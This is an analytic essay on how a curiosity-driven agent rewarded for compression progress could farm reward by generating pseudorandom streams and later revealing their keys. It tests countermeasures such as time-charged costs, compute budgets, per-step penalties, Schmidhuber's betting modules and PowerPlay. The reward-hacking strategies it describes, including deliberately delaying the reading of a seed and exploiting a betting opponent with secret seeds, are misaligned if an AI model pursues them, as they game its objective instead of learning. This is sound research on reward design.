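This makes the bound on Kolmogorov complexity relevant to a real agent. A learner given the digits of π has to find the rule among a vast number of possible programs, but here the right program is already in the record, next to the action that started it, and it runs quickly. A compressor that has learned how the computer works can predict that the screen will show whatever the typed program computes. It can then encode the stream in about 200 bits as it arrives, which leaves no further compression to gain.

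This assumes that the old compressor applies what it knows to new observations. If it stored them raw until its next update, the agent would get reward even in the dark room, for observations it could already have predicted.

For the agent to earn anything from its own stream, something must keep the compressor from using the record.

### If the compressor cannot run the code

Schmidhuber leaves the choice of compressor open. One of the simplest he mentions predicts the next input as a linear function of the current input and the latest action. Such a compressor will never execute a program it finds in its history. It will treat every stream as noise, but it will also be unable to use a disclosed key, so the agent gets no reward before or after the disclosure.

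The agent gets a reward if its compressor cannot run code at first and later learns to. Suppose it stores ten self-made streams raw, at 10 million bits in total, and then learns how the computer works, which takes 20,000 bits to describe. Each stream then needs about 200 bits, so the total falls to 22,000 bits and the reward is 9,978,000. An eleventh stream needs about 200 bits from the start, so it brings no reward. The agent has also learned how its computer runs programs, which is true and useful knowledge about its world.

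To keep getting reward, the agent would need a computer that works in some way its compressor has not yet learned. Each such computer would give reward only once, as each new kind of rule does for an artist.

### If the seed comes from physical randomness

Now suppose the agent attaches a chip that draws 256 bits from thermal noise and feeds them to the generator as a seed without displaying them. The history contains the generator's code and the command that started it, but these do not determine the seed, so no compressor can work it out. The compressor must encode the stream at its full length. When the agent then reads the chip, it collects 999,744 bits of reward. It can repeat this as often as it likes with the same equipment. The seed in the version that Looks describes fits this case.

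In each round, the history gains only 256 bits of new information in Kolmogorov's sense, all from the seed. The reward is about 3,900 times as large. By Levin's result on random processing, those 256 bits almost certainly contain no information about anything else in the world.

The agent gets this reward only if it reads the chip after the stream has arrived. A controller that learns from reward will therefore learn to delay reading information that was available from the start, which is odd behaviour for an agent designed to be curious.

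The agent may not need a chip. Schmidhuber's history contains inputs, actions and rewards, but not necessarily the controller's internal calculations. Suppose the controller keeps a seed in private memory, performs a long series of random-looking actions computed from it, and then acts out the seed itself. The compressor has to reproduce the whole history, including the actions, so it first stores them in full and compresses them once the seed appears. A designer could prevent this by letting the compressor read the controller's memory, or by treating the actions as given and counting only the bits needed to encode the inputs. Neither change would stop the agent from farming reward with the chip, whose seed lies outside the agent.

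### If the code takes too long to run

Even with the generator's code and seed, a compressor might be too slow to reproduce the data as it arrives. Suppose the generator needs 10¹² steps for every 1,000 bits. Schmidhuber's machine, at 10 trillion operations per second, would need ten seconds to compute each second of a stream of 10⁵ bits per second. The stream would have to come from a faster machine, or from one that had started earlier.

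The agent cannot predict the stream in time, but it gets no reward from the stream when compression is measured by length alone, because running time does not count. The old compressor already contains the instruction to run recorded programs, so it can encode the stream in about 200 bits if given enough time, and the new compressor can do no better.

A designer could instead set a time limit that every compressor must meet. Both the old and the new compressor would then have to store the stream raw, and the reward would again be zero. To earn a reward, the agent would have to get more computing time, which is the kind of progress that Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure, or find a faster way to compute the same output. With a fixed time limit, it could earn a reward again only by finding another shortcut, and a well-designed generator may have no shortcuts.

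An agent whose compressor has a time limit can still earn rewards from other kinds of computation. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and small patterns appear that stay fixed, oscillate or travel across the grid. An agent that programmed the game has the rule and the starting grid in its record. If its compressor can run the rule without a time limit, it can encode every later grid in a few bits, and the agent earns nothing by noticing the patterns. If running the rule takes too long, the agent can predict later grids better by learning which patterns exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues expect that a time-limited observer would need to learn more of these patterns as the grid grows, though they have not proved it. Giving the compressor unlimited time to run recorded code therefore removes the reward for a pseudorandom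 stream with a chosen seed, but also the reward for discovering patterns in the Game of Life.

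## Does charging for computation and time stop it?

Computing a long pseudorandom stream takes processor time, as does recomputing it from the key, and observing the stream uses up part of the agent's life. A designer might hope to end the farming by making the agent account for this computation and time. The designer could count running time against a compressor, limit the computation a compressor may use, penalize every step the agent executes, or rely on the agent to notice what else it could have done with the time. All four measures can deter the agent from searching for an unknown key, but an agent that waits for the key to be disclosed hardly has to search.

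### The time-charged cost

Schmidhuber's alternative to the length cost adds the logarithm of the running time:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

Here τ(p, h) is the number of steps that program p takes to reproduce the history h, and logarithms are to base 2. Halving the running time lowers the total by one, the same as removing one bit from the program. A 300-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps has the same total, 320, as a 310-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps.

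This exchange rate comes from Levin's work on searching through programs. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* uses a search called FAST, which proceeds in phases. In phase i it runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of length l gets 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so FAST halves the time it gives to each. The phase in which a string x first appears is its Levin complexity, rounded up to a whole number:

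Kt(x) = minimum over all programs p that output x of [ l(p) + log t(p, x) ]

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. FAST needs at most about 2ᴷᵗ⁽ˣ⁾⁺¹ steps to get that far. The lowest possible time-charged cost of a string is thus roughly the logarithm of the time that a search through all programs would take to find it.

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) uses the same idea to make predictions. A prior is a probability assigned before seeing any evidence, and the speed prior gives low probability to data that take long to compute. Schmidhuber assumes that the data come from a machine with limited resources, as he puts it in *The New AI* (2003). All the data that no method can compute within t steps should then have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that,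 up to a constant factor, a program of length l that runs for t steps adds 2⁻²ˡ/t to the speed prior of its output. They also study a variant where the program adds 2⁻ˡ/t, which matches the time-charged cost exactly.

### Looks's calculation

Looks compared the two cost measures on Rayhawk's example, in which an n-bit seed generates a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. He assumes the compressor may be almost any program, including one that tries every possible seed. Such a program contains the generator, an instruction to try each seed, and the first bits of the sequence to test the seeds against. Once a seed reproduces those bits, the program prints the rest.

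Under the length cost, this program is already about as short as one that contains the seed. Singling out one of 2ⁿ seeds takes about n bits of the sequence, plus a few more to make a coincidental match unlikely. With a 256-bit seed and a 266-bit opening, the chance that a wrong seed also fits is about one in a thousand. Revealing the seed lets the agent replace 266 bits with 256, for a reward of ten bits. Looks concludes that the problem disappears if running time isn't counted.

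He then adds the penalty for time. Testing all the seeds takes on the order of n·2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log n. Looks puts the total penalty at about n + log n before the reveal and about n afterwards, so the reveal gains at most about log n, or 8 bits for a 256-bit seed.

His count leaves out two things. The search program must store the opening of the sequence, which adds n bits to the cost before the reveal. The program that contains the seed must still write out the sequence, which takes at least L steps for a sequence of L bits and adds log L to the cost afterwards. With both included, and the generator's code dropped because it appears on both sides, the figures are:

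before ≈ 2n + log n
after ≈ n + log L
gain ≈ n + log n − log L

(This correction is an original calculation, not from Looks's paper.) For Looks's own sequence, L is 2ⁿ, so log L equals n and the gain is log n. His result stands because the two omissions cancel. They don't cancel for shorter sequences. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit stream, the gain is 256 + 8 − 20, or 244 bits, about thirty times his figure.

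The gain can approach n but exceed it by at most a few bits, so the length of the key limits it, however long the stream is. An agent could respond by using longer keys. With a 500,000-bit key and a million-bit stream, the charge before the reveal is about a million bits whether the agent stores the stream raw or searches for the key. After the reveal, the charge is about half a million. The agent earns half a bit per bit of the stream, which is half the maximum possible.

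The speed prior's own weighting counts each bit of length twice, but this does not change the formula for the gain. The stored opening and the key have about the same length, so doubling both leaves the difference between them unchanged.

### A search that nobody can run

These figures assume that the agent's old compressor already contains the search program. The reward for a million-bit stream with a 256-bit key depends heavily on whether it does:

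| What the old compressor contains | Cost before the key | Cost after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key itself | 276 | 276 | 0 |
| A search through all keys | 520 | 276 | 244 |
| The stream, stored raw | 1,000,020 | 276 | 999,744 |

The costs are time-charged, at one step per bit of output, and leave out the generator's code.

An agent gets no reward from disclosure of the key if it has already found the program that minimises the time-charged measure. Levin complexity, which charges for running time, is a minimum over all programs, including one with the key written into it. Disclosing the key therefore does not change the stream's Levin complexity, and it only helps an agent that has not found the best program.

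An agent that predicted with a speed prior would be similarly hard to fool. Filan and colleagues prove that such a predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a fixed program computes in polynomial time, which includes the output of a good generator with a fixed seed. This is consistent with the assumption that no fast algorithm can predict a good generator, because the guarantee is for one fixed program whose output keeps growing. The factor of about 2²⁵⁶ for finding the program with the right key therefore counts as a constant, but it is prohibitive for a real agent. Filan and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either version of the prior in general.

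The search program has the same difficulty. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) observes that trying every candidate answer always succeeds eventually, but can take time exponential in the length of the answer. Schmidhuber's example machine, which performs 10 trillion operations per second, would need about 3 × 10⁶⁶ seconds to find a 256-bit key, and a human lifetime is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. His agent has to evaluate a compressor before it can collect any reward for it. If it evaluates the search program by running it, it will never finish.

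The last row of the table therefore describes the agent Schmidhuber has in mind. Looks similarly says that the principle of compression progress is meant for agents with too little computing power to try every seed, so the length cost removes the problem only for agents that nobody can build. He proposes to solve the problem by giving some kinds of data more weight than others.

For an agent that stores the stream raw, the time charge makes almost no difference. Assume that the cipher takes 100 operations for each bit, while copying a stored bit takes one. This figure is high, since ordinary processors encrypt with far fewer operations. Recomputing the first stream then takes 100 times as long as copying it, which reduces the agent's reward by about 7 bits. The charge is the logarithm of the running time for the whole history, so each later stream adds less. Over 100 rounds, the time charge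 reduces a total reward of nearly 100 million bits by about 13 bits.

A designer could change the exchange rate between bits and running time. *Frontier Search* notes that there is sometimes good reason to favour short programs over fast ones much more strongly than Levin's rule does, or the reverse. To cancel the reward in the first round, the designer would have to value each halving of running time at about 150,000 bits. The agent would then earn more by making its compressor twice as fast than by discovering the law of gravity, which was worth 139,500 bits in the example with 1,000 falling apples. Even this would stop only the first round. By the second, the history is longer, so recomputing one stream slows the whole replay by a smaller factor. The extra running time from using the second key then counts for at most about 850,000 bits, which is less than the 999,744 bits the key saves.

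One could instead let the agent claim credit for the search program without running it, if it can prove the program would work. Schmidhuber discusses a design of this general kind, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. An agent that built the encrypting device knows its generator and key length. It could show that a search would almost certainly recover the stream, and the reveal would then earn it nearly nothing under the length cost.

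But the agent would also lose reward for some real discoveries. Suppose its data lists large numbers with their prime factors. A short program can find the factors by trying every possible divisor, so the agent could immediately claim to have compressed them away. If it later invented a fast method of factoring, it would earn no reward because the compressed data would be no shorter.

### A fixed computing budget

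Suppose the designer limits how many operations a compressor may use for each bit it reproduces, and disqualifies any compressor that exceeds the limit. This rules out the search program. Before the reveal, the best compressor the agent can use stores the stream raw, so the reward is 999,744 bits. The limit therefore increases the reward for farming, since the agent that received credit for the search earned only 244 bits.

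The budget helps only if it is too small for the cipher. If Schmidhuber's machine observes 10⁵ bits per second, it has 10⁸ operations for each bit, and a cipher that needs 100 operations per bit uses a millionth of them. The designer would have to cut the budget by a factor of a million. Newton's law would probably still fit the budget, since it predicts a 10-bit position with a few arithmetic operations, but many other useful models would not. A small neural network that performs a million multiplications to predict 1,000 bits takes 1,000 operations per bit, ten times as many as the cipher.

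Raising the budget until the agent can find the keys by itself does not work either. The machine performs about 2⁷⁵ operations in a human lifetime. An 80-bit key has 2⁸⁰ possible values, so even at one operation per key, a complete search would take about 40 lifetimes. Adding one bit to the key offsets each doubling of computing power.

The agent needs a generator that takes far less work to run than to break, such as a cipher. In *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms*, Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues study a different kind, built from functions that are hard to compute. The output of such a generator looks random to every circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) up to a chosen size. Ideally, the generator would run for only slightly longer than that size, with a seed whose length is the logarithm of the size. Theorists want to use them to remove the randomness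 from algorithms. These generators would be of little use to an agent farming reward, because a compressor limited to the chosen size could not recompute the output even from the seed. A budget stops the scheme only if it is too small to run the least demanding generator of the kind the agent needs.

### A price for every step

Instead of using a logarithm or a limit, the designer could subtract a fixed amount of reward for every operation the agent executes. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, treat computation as a valuable resource that an agent needs some way to use well, and subtracting reward for its use is perhaps the simplest way. A betting game that Schmidhuber built in 1997 also accounts for the computation used.

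Let c be the price in bits of reward per operation. A round of farming then pays if

L − n > c × (number of operations in the round)

If the cipher takes 100 operations per bit, the agent needs about 100 operations to make each bit of the stream and another 100 to recompute it from the key. A million-bit stream therefore takes about 200 million operations. Farming stops yielding a net reward when c exceeds about 0.005 bits per operation, or one bit for every 200 operations.

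With a charge that high, the agent would lose reward by making ordinary discoveries. The reward for the law of gravity would offset the charge for about 28 million operations. Schmidhuber's machine performs that many in three millionths of a second, so the agent would lose more reward than it gained unless it found the law within that time.

If the penalty is instead one bit per billion operations, the agent can spend up to 14 seconds of its machine's time finding the law of gravity before the penalty cancels the reward. The penalty does limit the forum game, where one player must search for a key with k random bits. If testing a key takes 1,000 operations, a million-bit reward covers a search through about a trillion keys, so the game yields no net reward when k is more than about 40. But the penalty for a round of encrypt and reveal is a fifth of a bit, because the disclosed key saves the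 agent from having to search for the regularity.

In Yudkowsky's version, a separate device does the encrypting. If the designer charges only for the agent's own operations, the charge covers recomputing the stream but not making it. To close this gap, the designer would have to charge for all computation the agent causes, including on other devices.

### When farming beats looking at the world

An hour of watching encrypted streams is an hour in which the agent does not study anything else. In Schmidhuber's account, an agent gets bored with data when making them compressible costs more than making other data compressible. If the controller weighs its options correctly, it will farm when farming pays more per second. (The condition below and its numbers are original.)

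Let B be the number of bits per second the agent can observe, and W the number the device can produce. Each round consists of a stream of L bits with an n-bit key, followed by a delay of d seconds while the agent reads the key, works out how to use it and calculates its reward. Let q be the fraction of ordinary observations, measured in raw bits, that the agent would store at full length on arrival and later learn to compress away. Farming beats looking at the world when

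(L − n) / (L / min(B, W) + d) > q × B

The left side is the farming reward per second, and min(B, W) is the slower of the two speeds. If farming also reduces the agent's external reward, that loss per second goes on the right side.

At 100 operations per bit, Schmidhuber's machine can produce 10¹¹ bits of cipher output per second, but its sensory stream carries only 10⁵. One second of computing would fill that stream for more than eleven days, so the stream's capacity limits how fast the agent can observe the output.

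| Length of stream | Time to observe it | Delay per round | Reward per second | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ bits | 10 seconds | 1 second | 90,886 | 91% |
| 10⁶ bits | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 277 | 0.3% |
| 3.6 × 10⁸ bits | 1 hour | 1 hour | about 50,000 | 50% |
| 8.64 × 10⁹ bits | 1 day | 1 hour | about 96,000 | 96% |

The last column is the value of q that the world would have to exceed. A long delay ruins short rounds, but the agent can make the streams longer.

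If one apple falls every second and the agent learns the law after 1,000 falls, it earns about 140 bits per second over that period. Farming with a one-second delay earns about 650 times as much. But the apples use only a small part of the agent's bandwidth, so for a fairer comparison, suppose that other phenomena, just as regular and as new, fill the rest. The agent would then save 70 per cent of the bits it observes, and still earn less than by farming at 91 per cent.

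If the device produced only 100 bits per second, the agent would get more reward from the apples during the first 1,000 falls. After that the agent knows the law, the apples give no more reward, and even the slow device is better. For farming to stay the worse choice, the world has to keep offering new regularities that the agent can learn fast enough, for its whole life. Nobody knows how q develops for an agent that learns for a very long time. Such an agent would probably find farming least attractive when it is young and almost everything around it is new.

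The delay grows as Schmidhuber's agent ages, because it tests both the old and the new compressor on its entire history. If replaying each stored bit takes 100 operations, replaying the history once takes a millionth of the agent's age. After 58 days, the two tests together take ten seconds, as long as the agent takes to observe a million-bit stream. After a human lifetime, they take 100 minutes, and day-long streams would still earn about 93 per cent of the maximum. Schmidhuber wants to find ways to measure progress without frequent tests on the whole history, and these would also reduce the computation and time that farming takes.

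An impatient agent is even more inclined to farm. Looks discusses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that arrives after time t is worth about r/(1 + t) now. Psychologists have found this pattern in people and many animals. With time in seconds, a reward ten seconds away is worth an eleventh of its size, and a discovery a year away would need to save almost three million times as many bits to be as attractive as one ten seconds away. Schmidhuber's agent does not discount, so it can at least wait for a slow discovery.

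### Curiosity only in spare time

In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues treat time as one of three scarce resources, along with energy and input (everything the machine observes). They insist on measuring time with an external clock, because a count of processor cycles doesn't show how slow a machine is. A designer can set a threshold for each resource, and a machine that crosses one while pursuing a goal fails at that goal.

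The paper proposes a schedule with three kinds of activity. During Work, the machine pursues goals its user has set and does not explore. During Play, when it has no goals left or does not know how to reach them, it explores out of curiosity. During Dream, when nobody can supervise it, the machine is disconnected from the environment, processes what it has recorded and makes its skills run faster. The paper is conceptual, reports no tests of the schedule, and does not discuss data that the machine makes for itself.

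A machine on this schedule could farm only during Play, unless it could also feed itself streams while disconnected. Farming would not interfere with its work as long as its user kept it busy, but the curiosity reward during Play would be as easy to farm as before. Farming would also defeat the purpose of Play, which is to learn things that later help the machine work.

Steunebrink and colleagues also doubt that a machine can store everything, because sensors may eventually produce data faster than it can be stored. Limited storage would limit the length of the streams, but a million bits take up only 125 kilobytes.

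Steunebrink and colleagues' ranking of resources gives a better reason not to use the key. They say that time is generally more valuable than memory, so a machine should use a little more memory if that makes it substantially faster. Replacing a stored stream with a key saves disk space, the least valuable resource in their main example, but uses computing time whenever the machine needs the stream again. A machine rewarded only for saving resources, weighted in this way, would keep the stream as it is. It would still be rewarded for learning the law of gravity, which saves time and energy on later tasks such as catching things. But Steunebrink and colleagues keep Schmidhuber's reward for compressing input as a separate drive, and under that drive the million bits saved by using the key still count in full.

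They do write that play needs supervision, and that ideally a user who notices the machine exploring something unrelated to its purpose can interrupt it and suggest a better task. It would be easy to notice a machine that spends its time decoding streams of 1s.

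## How did Schmidhuber's own systems handle self-made experiments?

In 1997, twelve years before his critics described encrypt and reveal, Schmidhuber designed a curious system that could run experiments inside its own memory. Two modules in this system compose programs and bet on the results, and the loser of each bet gives reward to the winner. Their total reward stays the same, so the modules cannot raise it by surprising each other, however often they do so. His later design, PowerPlay, has no curiosity reward. It searches for the task that takes the least computation to find and learn among those it cannot yet do.

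Schmidhuber did not regard experiments on a system's own computations as a loophole. He writes that an agent whose predictor covers the results of internal computation will be motivated to look for new patterns among its own abstractions as well as in what it sees. If the predictor covers the agent's actions, the agent has a reason to learn new movements, such as a dance, even when it gets no sensory feedback from them.

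### Two modules that bet

Schmidhuber's 1990 agent had to predict every detail of its next input, down to single pixels. Schmidhuber (1999), in *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution*, describes an agent that chooses what to predict and can ignore the rest. In front of a noisy screen, for example, it could predict whether the screen is on and leave the individual pixels alone. The game that decides what is worth predicting has six steps:

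1. Two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", agree on a program written in a general-purpose programming language. The program can act on the outside world, compute something in an internal storage, or do both.
2. One module predicts a result of running the program and offers a bet on it.
3. The other module accepts by predicting the opposite, or declines.
4. If it accepts, the system runs the program and checks the result.
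5. The loser pays the winner.
6. The loser learns from its mistake. The simplest method is to copy the winner onto the loser.

In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time*, Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) give an example in which the modules might bet on whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 if a program runs until it reaches a special interrupt action. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

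The storage counts as part of the environment, so a question about cell 15 is treated like a question about a falling apple. After the loser has learned, both modules give the same answer, so the winner has to find another topic they disagree on.

Both modules learn through the success-story algorithm, which keeps a change to a module's behaviour only if the module has collected reward faster since the change. Running a program takes time, whether it computes or moves a robot arm, and so lowers the reward per unit of time. The algorithm therefore favours experiments that are quick to find and run. Time spent searching for an experiment counts as well as time spent running it, whereas the time-charged cost includes only the compressor's running time.

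### The key game as a series of bets

Whether a bet is worth accepting depends on how confident a module is. (The calculations here and below are original, and apply the published rules to invented figures.) Suppose a module thinks its prediction is right with probability q, and let c be the reward it could have earned elsewhere while the experiment runs. The expected value of the bet is

q − (1 − q) − c = 2q − 1 − c

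The module should bet only if q is greater than (1 + c)/2. Since the two predictions contradict each other, their true probabilities of being right add up to 1. If both modules think they have a better than even chance, at least one of them overestimates its chance.

This already discourages bets on pseudorandom data. Suppose the program runs a good generator on a 256-bit seed and the question is whether the thousandth bit is a 1. Before the program runs, a bounded learner can do no better than guess, so q is one half for both modules. The bet then has an expected value of −c, so neither module should accept it.

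To profit, one module needs to know something that the other does not. This is difficult because the modules have to agree on the program, so both can see any seed written into it. But suppose a designer gave the left module a private chip that draws seeds from thermal noise. The left module could work out the stream in advance and offer bets on it, and the right module would lose every bet it accepted. After 100 such bets, the left module would have gained 100 and the right module would have lost 100, for a combined reward of zero. By comparison, an agent rewarded for compression progress earned 99,969,400 bits from 100 rounds of encrypt and reveal.

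The size of the stream also matters less, because each question is worth one point however much data the program produces. The left module could propose a separate question about each of the million bits, but the right module can decline them all. If the right module learns to decline after ten losses, the left module gains ten points in total from secret seeds.

The left module can farm reward only if the right module agrees to the experiment, and the right module loses reward by agreeing. Zero-sum rewards alone would not stop the farming, because each module maximises its own reward, not the total, and would exploit its opponent forever if it could.

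### When declining goes too far

Because a module can decline bets, a real discovery can also go unrewarded. Suppose the left module has discovered the law of gravity and offers bets on where an apple will be after one second. The right module, which hasn't learned the law, would lose these bets just as it lost the bets about secret seeds. If it has learned that a confident opponent usually wins, it will decline, and the left module will earn nothing.

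Bets about apples and bets about secret seeds start to differ only if the right module keeps accepting them for a while. Losing bets about apples can teach it the law, after which it stops losing them, but losing bets about secret seeds teaches it nothing about the next seed. The module could tell the two apart by checking whether its losses in each kind of bet were shrinking. But it would then be measuring learning progress, which the betting game does not reward. Once the module has learned about apples, its reward for bets about them rises from −1 to 0, which it could have had by declining from the start.

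The game therefore needs players who are sometimes overconfident, as two modules that start with random programs will be. Schmidhuber's description of the design relies on this, since it directs the system to topics where both modules have confident but different opinions. Repeated losses should make a good learner more cautious, and two very cautious modules would stop betting. Making the game zero-sum removes the inflated reward, but it gives the pair no positive reason to continue.

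### Cheap surprises

Trivial questions about the storage are harder to rule out than secret seeds. A program might add cells 3 and 8, multiply the sum by cell 2, and compare the last digit of the product with cell 15. The modules can confidently predict different results because they have learned different shortcuts from experience. One wins the bet, the other learns, and they can move on to another arbitrary combination of cells. The supply of surprises will shrink if the modules learn general rules of arithmetic from these bets, but it will not run out if they only memorise the results of particular programs.

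The pressure to save time makes such questions more attractive. Suppose a module wins 60 per cent of its bets for a while, an average gain of 0.2 points per bet. It earns 200 points per second if each experiment takes a millisecond in the storage, but only 0.02 points per second if each takes ten seconds with an apple. The time penalty that discourages long computations thus makes short ones 10,000 times as rewarding per second as looking at the world. The advantage lasts only until the opponent catches up or starts to decline the bets, but the modules can then switch to another topic that is quick to test.

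All bets have the same stake, so a module gains no more by settling a deep question than a shallow one. Discovering the law of gravity can still earn a module more overall, because it can then win many different bets before its opponent learns the law. But it would gain almost nothing if the opponent learned quickly.

The published experiments do not establish how far the modules drift towards trivia. Schmidhuber reports that the system passed through several stages of development, both with and without external reward, and mentions plots of how often it used each action. Curiosity reward also sped up the collection of external reward in the game, as it did in some of his other systems. The overview gives these results without figures. The results are evidence that the modules do not settle on one kind of experiment from the start, and that their bets need not interfere with an outside goal.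 None of the experiments tested a case in which one module has access to a secret seed.

Schmidhuber thought the reward-maximising method was the part to replace, and suggested more general and powerful methods for future versions. In the key game, a better method would help the left module learn sooner that secrets earn reward and help the right module learn sooner that it should decline.

### PowerPlay and the cheapest unsolved task

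Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, takes a different approach. The system has a problem solver, which may be an ordinary computer program or a neural network, and a growing list of tasks the solver has learned. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, and accepts the pair if it can show three things:

- the old solver cannot do the new task;
- the modified solver can do it;
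- the modified solver can still do every task on the list.

The system then adds the task to the list, keeps the modified solver and starts again. It does not maximise a sum of future rewards. Each search ends at the first pair of task and solver that passes the test, so a task that produces a terabyte of output counts as much as one with a one-bit answer.

In one example, a task consists of an input pattern, the required output, and limits on the solver's number of steps and its length in bits. A task can also be to reach a goal in an environment, for instance by steering a robot. Because the limits are part of the task, doing an old task with less time or memory counts as a new task. Schmidhuber calls the resulting jump in efficiency a "wow-effect".

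The usual versions of PowerPlay search through pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, favouring pairs that have short descriptions and take little time to check, much like the FAST search through all programs. They count the computation needed to invent the task, change the solver and check the old skills. Checking the old skills can take most of the time, since a small change to the solver might damage any of them. If the solver consists of separate parts and the system tracks which tasks depend on each part, it needs to retest only the tasks that depend on the part it changed. Another version penalises the time and memory that solutions use and lets the solver forget parts of old solutions, provided its average performance on earlier tasks does not fall.

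### Secret keys in PowerPlay

Suppose a task requires the solver to print a million bits from a generator whose key is given in the input. The old solver cannot run the generator but the new one can, so PowerPlay accepts the task. If PowerPlay then proposes the same task with a different key, the solver can already do it, so the task is inadmissible. PowerPlay therefore counts all the keys as examples of one skill, while the reward for compression progress counts new savings for each key.

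To make further tasks of this kind, the system would have to leave the key out of the input and store it in the solver. The solver would then have to produce the stream for one particular key when given, say, input number 7. The old solver cannot do this, so the task is admissible. But the candidate that proposes it has to specify 256 random bits, and a search like FAST would take about 2²⁴⁶ times as long to reach it as to reach a similar candidate with a ten-bit key.

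PowerPlay could save most of those bits by copying a key from its own records, perhaps one it has read from a thermal chip, since a pointer into the records might take 40 bits. Even then, printing a million bits takes at least a million steps, which in this kind of search delays a candidate about as much as 20 more bits of description. PowerPlay would find the task of printing only the first bit much sooner, and it gets nothing extra for length, so it has no tendency to make long streams.

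PowerPlay's greedy search also helps prevent reward farming. Encrypt and reveal requires an agent to store data now so that it can benefit from a key later. PowerPlay does not plan for later tasks, so it has no reason to leave a solution inefficient and improve it afterwards. Inefficient solutions will still arise, because the first one found is seldom the most efficient. If the system shortens a solution from 10,000 bits to 5,000 one bit at a time, it can count 5,000 new tasks. To prevent this, Schmidhuber suggests requiring each improvement to exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 100 bits, the same reduction yields fewer than 50 tasks.

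### Does PowerPlay drift to trivial tasks?

PowerPlay begins with trivial tasks by design. One of Schmidhuber's examples is copying part of the input to the output. The system can accept such tasks at first, but not once the solver has learned to copy in general. It therefore has to spend some of its time checking that the solver cannot already do the new tasks. Schmidhuber compares this to infants, who keep inventing tasks and lose interest in them once they know the solution.

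This protects against repeating a rule, but an arbitrary fact has no rule. Suppose the system invents the task of answering 1 to one 30-bit pattern and 0 to another. The solver can store each pattern with its answer in a table, at 31 bits per entry. Learning one entry does not help with any other, so every pattern the solver currently gets wrong offers another admissible task. There are about a billion 30-bit patterns, and the system can use longer ones when those run out. Table entries are also quick to check, because adding one does not affect the others.

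Still, the search may well find a general rule first, because an instruction that applies to every input is often shorter than an exception that has to spell out a 30-bit pattern. But as the solver collects skills, a new rule also has to include a test for when it applies, or it will break the old skills. Whether the search next finds a rule or an exception depends on the solver and on the language in which the system writes its candidates.

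The solver's limited size eventually stops the table from growing. Schmidhuber expects the system to outgrow trivial tasks by compressing its earlier solutions, and the limit explains why it would have to. At one new entry per second, a million-bit table would be full in about nine hours. To accept another task without forgetting old ones, the system would then have to find regularities that let one piece of code do several jobs. Truly arbitrary answers have no such regularities, so the system would have to make room by compressing other skills, and further progress would have to come from tasks that share some structure.

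How soon this happens depends on the storage limit. At the same rate, a one-gigabyte table would take about eight years to fill. Schmidhuber also considers versions in which the system's programs can acquire more processors and storage, and such a system could delay the need to compress by getting more storage. The search would count the effort of acquiring it, but that might well be less than the effort of finding a new general skill.

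Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2013), in *First experiments with PowerPlay*, tested the method with a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output at one step back in at the next. The network's connection strengths encode programs that can signal when they have finished. It learned a growing set of tasks that the system had invented, passed through recognisable stages, and often reused code from earlier skills for later ones. This reuse is evidence against the worst case, in which each task gets its own entry in a table. But the system also preferred tasks that it could check quickly because they required few changes affecting earlier skills, and that preference favours isolated facts.

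Reusing skills across self-invented tasks also doesn't show that those tasks prepare a solver for anything else. Schmidhuber describes it as a "biologically inspired hope" that a solver trained this way will find it increasingly easy to solve problems posed from outside. The method tests new skills against old ones but doesn't test whether a skill is useful. A designer can add external tasks to the search. Like PowerPlay, the later *One Big Net For Everything* (2018) uses special inputs to specify which task a network should do, but here a user supplies the tasks. External tasks give the system useful work but don't show what it would choose for itself.

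### Thought experiments

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* revisits the 1997 idea with modern neural networks. One network generates experiments, each with a yes-or-no result, and another tries to predict the results. The system favours simple experiments that use few resources and whose results still surprise the predictor. In the first of two settings, the experiments run in an environment that also gives external reward, and they lead to effective exploration.

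In the second setting, the system makes its own data directly. The generating network produces the connection strengths of recurrent networks, and these networks are the experiments. They run without contact with any environment, and Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber call them pure thought experiments, by analogy with the work of mathematicians. They found that experiments that were interesting at first could become boring over time. A predictor that sees the connection strengths can learn how such networks tend to behave and apply this to networks it has not seen before, so the generator has to find a different kind of experiment to surprise it. A small network that implements a good cipher would be an exception, because the predictor's answers would stay at chance with every new key. Whether the generator keeps producing such networks then depends on whether it is rewarded for the predictor's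 surprise, as in 1990, or for what the predictor learns.

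## Does it help if the data must arrive through the environment?

The networks that Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber ran as thought experiments had no contact with any environment. A designer who distrusts reward from such sources might require the data to come through the environment. The reward could count only data that reaches the agent's sensors. A stricter version would also exclude any data the agent caused, and another would count only information about the environment.

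### Only sensory input counts

If only sensory input counts, the agent earns nothing for results it computes in its own memory. Schmidhuber's basic formula already comes close to this rule, because those results enter the history only if the designer extends the predictor to cover them. The rule would exclude the betting modules' questions about storage cells.

The rule also slows farming. Schmidhuber's example machine computes cipher output about a million times faster than its senses can take it in. If private results counted and the machine could store them, it could farm at that speed. Under the rule, the data it generates must come in through its senses, like all its other data.

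Farming would still be close to the best possible use of that channel. Yudkowsky's encrypting device is outside the agent, and its output reaches the agent's camera just as starlight does. The agent does not need a separate device, since it can connect its computer to a screen and watch the screen.

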